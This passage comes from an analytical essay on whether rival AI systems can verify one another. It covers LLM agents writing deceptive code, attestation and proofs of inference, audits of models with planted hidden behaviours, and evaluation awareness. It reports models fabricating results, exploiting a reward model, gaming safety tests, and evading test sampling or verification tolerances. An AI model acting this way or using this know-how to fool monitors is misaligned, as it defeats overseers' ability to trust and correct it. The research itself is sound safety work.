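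An agent that deals only with partners it fully understands will turn away some good ones. DupocBot, for example, defects on CupodBot because it cannot prove that CupodBot will cooperate, even though CupodBot does. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this caution, since it gives others a reason to become legible while protecting the cautious agent from exploitation. But the protection depends on good information. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a version of DupocBot that receives only a list of possible opponents can be exploited if the list is misleading.

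### Language models that write programs for one another

Language models can write and read programs, so researchers can also observe what agents do when they know that an opponent will read their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this in 2025 with Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model. Pairs of agents wrote Python programs to play a game for ten rounds, then saw the results before writing new programs. They went through this cycle ten times. Before writing each new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The programs could also read each other while they played. The researchers ran each pairing ten separate times.

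Some agents were instructed only to maximise their payoff, and others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone. A third group was allowed to use deception wherever it helped, including by writing code that would mislead a reader.

They played two games, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid on which coins of two colours appear. A player gains 1 point by picking up a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when its opponent picks up a coin of that colour.

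Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' methods and sometimes copied those methods. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Yet they did not do much better than their opponents. All three kinds of agent got their best results against cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds.

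The longer-run results depended on the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful kinds of agent become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting mixture.

In the experiment's Prisoner's Dilemma games, the programs became simpler over time because the agents found that basic reciprocal rules worked almost as well as anything else. In the Coin Game, the programs became more complicated until the final round, when they simplified slightly. An agent may therefore lose little by being legible where a good strategy is simple, but much more where it isn't. Dealings between AI powers would involve far more possibilities than either game, which suggests that a simple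 design could be a real handicap.

The programs also read each other's code much less after the first of the ten matches. The agents still adapted to each other, and GPT-4o judged that only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent. But the agents increasingly relied on the record of play and wrote what they had learned into their next program, which suggests that past behaviour can partly replace inspection when agents meet repeatedly.

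All the agents in this experiment were equally readable, so the results do not show how much a readable agent loses to an opaque one. The deceptive agents were instructed to deceive, so the results also do not show how often agents would choose to. Newer models are much better at reading code and would probably notice more feints, but they would also write more convincing ones.

### Trading programs that rivals could predict

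Automated traders on public blockchains show what can happen when real money depends on a program's behaviour. Ethereum is a public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions in batches called blocks. Whoever assembles a block can see users' transactions before they become final and profit by choosing their order (Torpey, 2026, *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*).

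Some trading bots use this visibility for "sandwich attacks". Suppose a token trades at 100 and a user's order allows a price of up to 102. A bot buys just before the user, which pushes the price to nearly 102. The user buys at that price, and the bot immediately sells at a profit. Like the seller whose floor the buyer could read, the user gets nearly the worst price they were willing to accept.

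In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used this method against three traders who ran such bots. Prosecutors alleged, according to CoinDesk (2024), that the brothers set up 16 validators, the computers that check and add new blocks, and then sent bait transactions to learn how the bots traded. According to the indictment, quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*, the brothers then proposed at least eight transactions that they knew the bots would try to exploit, and the bots spent about $25 million on thinly traded cryptocurrencies to resell at once.

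The trap also relied on a software bug. One of the brothers' validators was responsible for the block that contained these trades. Prosecutors said the validator sent a false digital signature, which revealed the block's contents early. The brothers then replaced their bait with transactions that sold the bots the same thinly traded currencies, completing the whole operation in 12 seconds.

A jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, as The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports. Clarke ruled that prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation, which a wire fraud conviction requires, but said the court was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke some other law. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes the judge's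 description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment" without the safeguards of a regulated market. The ruling spares the brothers a second trial, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026).

In June 2026, Torpey reported that someone had lured Jaredfromsubway, a bot notorious for sandwich attacks, into another such trap and taken about $7.5 million.

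Prosecutors say the brothers learned how the bots behaved by testing them. Refusing inspection would not have protected the bots, because anyone could send them a trade and watch the response. An advanced AI that kept its weights secret would face the same problem if it dealt with many strangers and responded to them predictably. Letting rivals read the AI adds to this risk, because a rival with a copy could rehearse the whole trap without sending any bait.

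The comparison is otherwise loose. The bots followed narrow rules within seconds, while a more capable agent might distrust an unusually good opportunity or limit its stake. The bots' predictability was also not enough to cause the 2023 loss, because the brothers needed the bug, which developers have since fixed. The ruling is more relevant to AI systems that deal with each other where no regulator has set rules. There, an agent that falls into a trap may have no legal remedy, at least if nobody lied to it.

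### Whether inspectable agents would win anyway

An agent may gain more than it loses by being readable. If others can verify it, it could borrow without collateral, disarm in step with a rival, or pool resources with another system. A group of AI systems that could verify one another might also avoid most of the supervision and infighting that slow large companies down, and outgrow rivals whose members could not. Competition would then favour inspectable systems, whether or not their developers cared about cooperation.

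The usual reply comes from evolutionary biology. Animals in a group would often do better if all of them cooperated, but a gene spreads if it helps its carriers enjoy the benefits without contributing. AI systems could free-ride in the same way. Suppose there are ten AI powers. Each loses 10 units of value by becoming inspectable, but doing so makes war less likely, which is worth 3 units to each of the ten. If all of them become inspectable, each gains 30 − 10 = 20. But a power that refuses while the other nine become inspectable gains 27. Since every power has the same incentive, all of them may refuse and gain nothing.

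This reply depends on outsiders sharing the benefits. If the inspectable powers can keep the gains to themselves, a power that refuses gets 0 instead of 27, so it would do better by joining. They can easily limit trade and credit to members, but a general peace is harder to restrict because outsiders also benefit when others stop damaging networks and supply routes.

Even when members can exclude outsiders, inspectable agents may fail to spread if they are too rare. Economists study this with models in which agents can observe each other's preferences or strategies and the more successful types multiply. In a simple version, agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before. Two inspectable agents verify each other and cooperate, so each gets 2. Opaque agents always defect, and inspectable agents defect against them, so both agents get 0 in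 any meeting that involves an opaque agent.

Suppose an inspectable agent loses c in each meeting because being legible requires a weaker design or extra computation. An opaque agent can also take e from it by reading it, as the buyer did to the seller. If x is the share of inspectable agents in the population, they average 2x − e(1 − x) − c, and opaque agents average ex. Inspectable agents do better when x is greater than (c + e)/2.

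| Cost of legibility (c) | Loss to each opaque reader (e) | Share at which inspectable agents begin to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any |
| 0.4 | 0 | Above 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Above 60% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | Never |

The same agents can therefore take over one population and die out in another. They do worst when rare, as any new design is at first. Three changes to the model show what would help or hurt them.

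Conditional disclosure, described earlier, would prevent an agent's losses to opaque readers. If the loss from being legible is 0.4, this lowers the threshold from 60% to 20%.

Inspectable agents would also do better if they met each other more often than chance. If they spend a quarter of their meetings with each other, they gain at least 0.5 per meeting from cooperation, which is more than the 0.4 they lose, even when they are very rare. A developer that released many copies of one inspectable system could create these conditions, and so could a few allied powers.

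Inspectable agents would have less of an advantage if agents could build trust in other ways. Suppose courts, reputations or repeated dealings already let any two agents earn 1.5 from each other. Inspection then adds only 0.5 when two inspectable agents meet. If being legible lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4, and inspectable agents lose nothing more to opaque agents that read them, they would spread only once they made up more than 80% of the population. Inspection should therefore give the greatest advantage where other sources of trust are weakest, such as between rival powers that answer to no common court.

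So far, no agent in the model could fake an inspection. Suppose instead that a defector can pass as an inspectable cooperator with probability m, and that a detected fake gets 0. In a population where almost all agents are inspectable, a fake averages 3m, while an honest agent gets 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Fakes spread if m is above about 53%, so an inspection that catches half of them is enough to keep them out. Higher stakes require better inspection. If a successful betrayal were worth 16 instead of 3, fakes would spread whenever they passed more than 10% of the time. Inspection good enough to support everyday trade could therefore be far too weak to support disarmament.

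Inspecting others takes resources, which gives free riders another opening. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues with full transparency, some populations ended up with DupocBot alone, but in most it survived alongside two less careful programs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, and TitForTatBot cooperates with any program that would cooperate with CooperateBot. All three get 2 from each other, so none gains on the rest, and the simulations deducted nothing from a program's score for searching for proofs.

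Suppose DupocBot's searches reduce its payoff by 0.1 per meeting. In a cooperative population, CooperateBot would then get 2 to DupocBot's 1.9 and slowly replace it, so successful inspection could lead to less inspection. CooperateBot would be free-riding on the programs that check, and once it was common, programs that exploit it could invade. No program can exploit DupocBot, so checking would become advantageous again as defectors multiplied. The population might then swing back and forth or settle into a mixture.

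Competition for partners might also change what AI systems want. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI would have a reason to alter its own goals if other agents could see at least part of them, if how those agents treated it mattered to it, and if the change would leave it better off as judged by its original goals. For example, an AI that cared only about making paperclips might make itself care about keeping its promises, because others would then trust it and it would end up with more paperclips.

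How much an agent changes its goals depends on the competition it faces. Miller and colleagues expect an AI much stronger than all others to keep its goals, since it doesn't need to please anyone. An AI with a few powerful peers would make some changes. Under intense competition among many equals, each could gain a small edge by giving up a little more of its original purpose, until all the survivors had nearly the same goals. Miller and colleagues argue informally, using a fictional story instead of a model, and they assume that AI systems can rewrite their goals precisely.

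An agent that rivals can read may lose its secrets, and it may also give up some of its original goals to become a more attractive partner. Suppose such a change wins an AI 20% more resources but diverts 10% of everything it has away from its original aim. The AI then has 8% more to spend on that aim, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If the extra resources come from rivals, the rivals will make the same change to win them back, and each will end up with no more than it had before and 10% less to spend on its original aim. If the deals create new wealth, for example by preventing wars, all of them can keep the 8% gain.

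## Whether the inspected program is the one that runs

An agent gains from being readable only if others believe that the program they read is the one that acts. Suppose two AI powers, A and B, agree not to attack each other's electricity grids. A gives B a complete copy of the agent that runs its cyber operations. After months of study, B correctly concludes that this agent would never attack. But A could have handed over the same copy even if it planned to attack with a different agent.

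### Four gaps between the copy and the conduct

An honest copy can mislead B in four ways:

- Substitution: A runs a different agent from the one it showed.
- Later change: A runs the agent it showed, but retrains it or edits its harness a week later.
- Altered inputs: the agent is the one B studied, but A has filled its memory with false reports that B is about to attack.
- A hidden agent: the agent keeps the peace, while another agent that also works for A attacks from a data centre B doesn't know about.

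Some of these gaps can arise without bad faith, since coding agents already rewrite parts of their own harness. But a power that wants to cheat will use whichever gap is easiest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that when states check each other's AI development, the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check. All four gaps also allow undetectable deviations, so if both powers can use them freely, the only agreements that will hold are those that would have held without reading each other's programs.

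### How attestation works

Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of which software is loaded, mainly addresses substitution. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Attestation typically works as follows:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip, where the owner should be unable to read it, and publishes the information that others need to recognise the chip's signature.
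2. When the machine starts, code built into the chip computes the hash of the first piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the next piece, and so on up to the agent's program and weights.
3. B sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs this number together with the hashes.
5. B checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with those of the copy it studied.

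The random number stops A from replaying an old answer that it recorded while the machine was running honest software.

Secure boot prevents a chip from running any system software that a chosen authority has not approved. Confidential Computing lets several parties give encrypted data to a program they have agreed on, which should be able to process the data without revealing it to anyone, including the machine's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

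If everything works, B learns that a genuine chip was running the right program when it answered, which rules out substitution on that machine at that moment. To guard against later changes, B has to repeat the challenge at unpredictable times or ensure that nobody can replace the approved system software. Altered inputs are harder to rule out, because the agent's memory changes as it works and B would need a trustworthy record of every change. Attestation cannot reveal a hidden agent on another machine, because a chip reports only on its own.

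B also has to trust the chip maker, which could keep copies of the keys or approve dishonest software. And B has to assume that A has not tampered with the chip, which is more reasonable in ordinary cloud computing, where customers use these features to keep their data from the company that rents out the machines. Between rival powers, A has the machine in its own building and could spend years and a national laboratory's budget on tampering with it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's stated security guarantee for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have repeatedly defeated hardware protections of this kind, sometimes on small budgets.

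Sealed cases, cameras and random inspections can make tampering easier to notice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing AI chips in a tamper-proof case with a separate processor that checks how they are used. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules the processor enforces. This processor can be simpler than the AI chip and easier to secure. But adding protection to existing chips may not be enough, because manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

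### Proving what a model computed

A cryptographic proof can show B that a particular model produced a particular output, even if B does not trust A's hardware. First, A publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash in that A cannot later change the weights without changing the commitment. A then provides a proof with each output that the committed weights produced it from a stated input.

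Until recently such proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that a reply of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from a model with 13 billion parameters would need about 23 days of computation for the commitments and another 18 for the proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. Much of the difference comes from proving the whole sequence at once instead of token by token. Per parameter and token, Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, the system behind the older estimate.

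Proving that a particular model produced an output still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving 1,000 messages of that length in a negotiation would cost $64. Two AI powers could easily afford this for their most important dealings, but not for everything their systems do.

Solberg's method closes the substitution and later-change gaps for every output that comes with a proof. It also detects secret inputs, because B must receive the full text that the model read. If A places a hidden instruction before the visible conversation, the proof doesn't match what B sees, and B rejects it. When the model's answer is partly random, a random number from B helps determine the result, so A cannot retry until it gets an answer it likes. A could still refuse to respond until B sends a number that produces such an answer, so B has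 to count refusals.

However, the proof does not show that the inputs are true, a problem that Sun and colleagues raise about commitments in general. If A gives its agent a false report about a third country, B can read the report and still have no way to check it. The proof also does not control what A does with the output. It can show that A's agent recommended peace, but A may ignore the recommendation or follow a hidden agent instead.

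AI chips round their calculations in ways that vary with the hardware and software, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard test text, the two versions agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time, so A must run the whole-number version and B must study that version instead of the original. The proofs also leak enough information that B could reconstruct all of A's weights after about 19,000 of them. The present system is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

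Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as a concurrent system, keeps the weights hidden. It works on a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. By default, each proof checks only one token, and the system does not check random choices. If A cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes as complete, which could matter if the missing part contained a condition or a warning.

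Some faster methods check less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and then reveals those along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method adds 0.97% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to answer, and that verification adds another 0.12%. Such small delays would make it practical to check routine work this way and reserve full proofs for decisions where a single false output could be disastrous.

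### Re-running a sample

B could instead recompute a random sample of A's past outputs. If A had used a different model for 1% of its outputs, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if A cheated only once in a million outputs, the same 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. B could recompute the crucial output after an attack, but that would only establish blame. Sun and colleagues similarly warn that detecting and punishing cheats works poorly when a rare betrayal can have an extreme payoff.

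Rounding also complicates verification. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If B tolerates small mismatches, A can use the tolerance to hide messages in its outputs or conceal changes to its software. *TOPLOC* accepts approximate matches and stores only 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it detected every change of prompt or numerical precision, and checking was much faster than the original computation. Those tests do not rule out cheating that stays within the tolerance.

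*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that B often needs no tolerance for differences between runs. Repeated runs on standard, unmodified software matched exactly when they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format and division of work between chips, and processed the same number of requests together. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model is running. The number of requests processed together varies, but recording it takes only one extra number per step. The exceptions to exact matching were certain routines for compressed models, in which the order of addition depends on unpredictable timing inside the chip.

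Exact matching can also expose some hidden work. If A secretly processes an extra request alongside the declared ones, the rounding in the declared outputs may change. But Cankaya found that when models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the results, so a hidden request would not be detectable from them.

B needs A's weights and the original inputs to reproduce A's outputs, but A will not want to hand them over. The check therefore has to happen somewhere both sides can trust.

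### Machines that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters" of computers for this purpose. B supplies, guards and operates the machines, so it can trust their results. A guards the room around them and controls every connection and person leaving it, so it can keep its weights inside. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. Only a short result comes out, such as "pass" or "fail". Neither side has to trust the other's guards, because each protects what it would lose if the other cheated.

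A and B could also build the machines together. They would agree on a simple public design, watch the manufacturing and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Taking apart advanced chips is slow because they can have up to 100 layers. The inspectors could save time by taking apart many copies at once, each down to a different layer, but this would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

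Running A's agent on such a machine would achieve more than re-running its outputs afterwards. If the machine also held the agent's memory and the controls for everything the agreement covers, A could not replace the agent, edit it or give it secret inputs without B's help. But A would lose sole control of its agent, and B could disable it by shutting down the machine. Like the Airlock described earlier, such a machine would suit shared funds better than a power's main defences.

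Another option is to leave A in control of its data centre but record everything that goes in or out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes attaching devices to every data cable to compute hashes of the traffic. B can later demand the data behind any hash, and A must send it to a protected facility for checking. A gateway removes hidden signals that the hashes would miss, such as messages encoded in the timing of data. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, using comparatively cheap parts. Making the system reliable against a hostile state would presumably cost much more.

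### Looking for hidden agents

All the methods described so far apply only to machines that B knows about. To find others, inspectors could track AI chips from the factory onwards, compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work, or interview its staff. Governments could protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet.

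These methods detect large projects much better than they detect single agents. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, such as training a leading model. Suppose A has declared 10,000 chips and B can measure their total workload to within 1%. A could use the equivalent of 100 chips without B noticing, which is enough to run many copies of an agent. Monitoring built into the chips might detect smaller uses, but only on chips that have it.

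B may therefore be able to rule out that A is secretly training a much stronger system, but not that a hidden agent exists. An agreement is safer if it limits the damage such an agent could do, for example by placing the weapons or money it would need under joint control.

### Handing over resources in stages

A and B can also reduce what each stands to lose if the other cheats. Suppose they want to swap resources, such as computing hardware suited to different tasks. Each side's share is worth 80 to itself and 100 to the other, so a completed swap gains each side 20. If A hands over its whole share first, B can keep both shares and gain 100.

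With ten equal instalments, A loses only 8 if B takes one and gives nothing back. But B still gains by cheating on the last instalment, because there is no further trade to lose. A can foresee this and withhold its own last instalment, which makes the ninth the last. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier instalment and can prevent the entire swap.

Shrinking instalments avoid this. Suppose each side always hands over slightly less than a fifth of what it has left to give. B could save almost 16 by withholding its first instalment, but it would lose slightly more than 16 in gains from the rest of the swap. The proportions are the same in every round, so B never gains by cheating as long as there is no fixed last round and B cares about later gains as much as present ones. After 20 rounds, less than 2% of the original amount is left to hand over.

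Two systems could also fund a jointly built successor in stages. This works only if the resources are divisible and no instalment gives either side a decisive advantage. A power that received half of its rival's weapons, for example, might attack. Staged exchange closes none of the four gaps, but it lets the parties cooperate when they are less confident that the gaps are closed.

### How the methods compare

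| Method | Main cost | What B must trust | Gaps it can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Secure chips, at up to $120 billion to replace 4 million | The chip maker, and that A has not tampered | Substitution, and later change if B keeps checking |
| Full cryptographic proof | 41–50 times the original computation | The cryptography and B's own computer | Substitution, later change and secret inputs, for each proved output |
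| Re-running a sample | Extra computation and a protected place to do it | A's records and the machine that repeats the work | The same three, for each output checked |
| Jointly guarded machine | Separate hardware, guards and some loss of control | B's own guards and its inspection of the hardware | The same three, for everything on the machine |
| Chip tracking and inspections | Staff, sensors and access to sites | Inspectors and records of where chips went | Hidden agents, mainly in large projects |
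| Handing over in stages | Delay | That no instalment is decisive | None, but it limits losses |

The methods work best in combination. For example, A could prove that a known agent had approved an action, while a jointly guarded machine blocked the action unless it received that proof. A hidden agent could still recommend actions, but it could not use anything the machine controlled.

### Where two distrustful powers could start

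Suppose A and B both buy chips from a company that neither trusts. Attestation alone then gives them little assurance, because the company may have helped either of them forge signatures, and another signature from the same company cannot rule this out.

Cryptographic proofs offer a better starting point. A rigged chip might fail to produce a proof, but it would not make a false proof valid. B can check Solberg's proofs in 19 to 56 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, so it could use an older or simpler chip that it made itself. But if A had secretly found a serious weakness in the cryptography, it could forge proofs that B would accept. This is a greater concern between advanced AI systems than between people, because the systems might be unusually good at finding such weaknesses.

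B can also re-run A's work on different hardware. Cankaya wrote software that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces, bit for bit, the calculations of several types of Nvidia chip, including a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. For further protection, B could repeat a calculation on chips from several suppliers. A hidden flaw would then go unnoticed only if every supplier had built in a flaw that produced the same wrong answer.

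Some useful parts do no computing, so nobody can hide a malicious program in them. Cankaya and colleagues use passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre to send a copy of the signal down a second fibre. Each side could in principle attach its own equipment and hash the same traffic independently. When the two sides need a random number, they use a coin-flip protocol. In a simple version, each side picks a long random number and publishes its hash, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can control the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. However, both must treat a refusal to reveal as cheating.

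Two such powers could therefore begin by verifying which model produced a particular message, using published mathematics and their own computers. With jointly examined equipment and access to each other's buildings, they could verify most of what happens in a declared data centre. Either would find it much harder to establish that the other had no capable agent running anywhere else.

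## Whether reading a neural network reveals what it will do

Suppose A has given B the authentic weights of an AI agent, and B knows that this agent runs A's cyber operations. B still has to work out whether the agent will keep A's promise not to attack B's electricity grid.

### What the inspector has to establish

Like DupocBot, B only has to establish one statement about its opponent, and it can do so without understanding the whole agent. Let W be the agent's weights, x everything the agent reads before it acts, and f(W, x) the action it takes. The statement is that f(W, x) is not an attack on the grid for any x in S, the set of situations the deal covers.

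S is too large for B to test every x. Each x includes the agent's instructions, its memory, news of the outside world and any message a stranger sends it, and the agent can behave very differently as these change, even if its weights stay the same. If the agent recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens.

With ordinary source code, B could rule out commands to its grid across all of S by finding one line that blocks them and confirming that nothing in the program can bypass it. A neural network has no such line, because every input passes through the same billions of numbers, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated abilities. Leskelä adds that interpreting an agent's decisions does not directly let others verify what it will do in a particular bargain, especially a hostile one.

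### Translating a network's internal activity

When a network reads an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn these into English. They make two modified copies of the model under study and train them together:

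1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet about a carrot. Before it began the second line, a text description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured, though imperfectly, something the model was using.

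The method can also expose a false statement, and B would like to know whether a promise is false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an early version of the model that rewrote a computer game and reported how the new strategy had done "in my runs", although it had run nothing. The description of its activations at that point called the passage a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

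But the descriptions also contain made-up claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the training does not penalise a false statement as long as the second copy can still rebuild the activation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers began the training with entirely implausible descriptions. The resulting system rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words. Longer training does not reliably fix this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their measures improved early in training, but that some auditing results could later worsen.

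Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so covering every word of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Activations exist only while the network is processing something, so B can read the agent only in situations B has thought to create.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) did this with 56 models. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

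The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered activations helped with the easier models but never matched the best prompting tools, and on the models trained most strongly against confession they did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% in the hardest group of models.

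The hardest group is probably the best guide for B, since a power that planned to cheat would train its agent against the tools it expected B to use. Real audits could be even harder, because the planted behaviours were narrow additions to an existing model, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that goals which emerge more diffusely may leave fainter traces.

Translated activations did better in a different audit. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. This motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the translation tool found the motive only 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, but auditors with other tools found it less than 3% of the time.

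A behaviour is easier to find once it has appeared. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with three planted goals, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of models that lacked the goals, and looked for patterns the comparison could not explain. Suppressing these patterns reduced their measure of the planted behaviour from 1 to 0. However, they used prompts they knew would trigger the behaviour, and B would not know which prompts to use.

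### Tests that the agent can recognise

B could also test copies of the agent, for example by showing one an undefended grid. But an agent that can tell when it is being tested can pass every test and still attack when the opportunity is real.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation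 awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Some models can also identify the particular test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Recognising a test matters to B only if it changes what the agent does. The evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in an environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that covert harmful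 behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This is a problem for B because A's agent could guess the purpose of any test from the terms of the agreement.

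It is unclear how test awareness affects the behaviour of Anthropic's latest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company's analysis of internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without it.

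Good tests could in principle deter an attack as well as predict one. Suppose A's agent gains 100 from a real attack, and A loses 10 if a copy attacks during a test. If the agent wants what A wants, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of being in a test is below 100/110, or about 91%. B could run 100 tests for every real opportunity. If the agent could not tell them apart, it would put the chance of a test at 99% and not attack. But one reliable clue is enough to remove this deterrent. If some detail appears in half of real opportunities but only one test in 10,000, an agent that sees it can put the chance of a test at about 2%, and it attacks.

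Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations with a new model, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. But B can't do this for a war between AI powers, because it has no record of earlier ones. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models are also probably not yet deployed on the high-stakes tasks that matter most, so being given such a task may itself suggest to a model that it is being tested.

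B could combine testing with reading. It would run a copy in an invented crisis, check its activations for signs that it recognised the test, suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that parts of this method work on Claude Opus 4.6. Their readings showed more test awareness when they strengthened the matching pattern in the model's activations and less when they weakened it. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* objects that nobody can confirm such a measure without data from real use. B would have to trust that a reading that worked in tests would work in a real crisis, the kind of inference it was trying to avoid.

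An agent could also attack so rarely that tests miss it, just as random checks of past outputs can miss a rare cheat. To see whether models could do this, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 and other models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When they had to find their own source of randomness, none of them ever took the action in 4,000 attempts. When the prompt supplied a random string, all of them managed it at least sometimes. These models therefore can't use the tactic without help, but a random number in the agent's input could be enough.

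### Reading what the agent writes to itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. B could read this reasoning without special tools, and an agent that plans an attack in writing leaves evidence.

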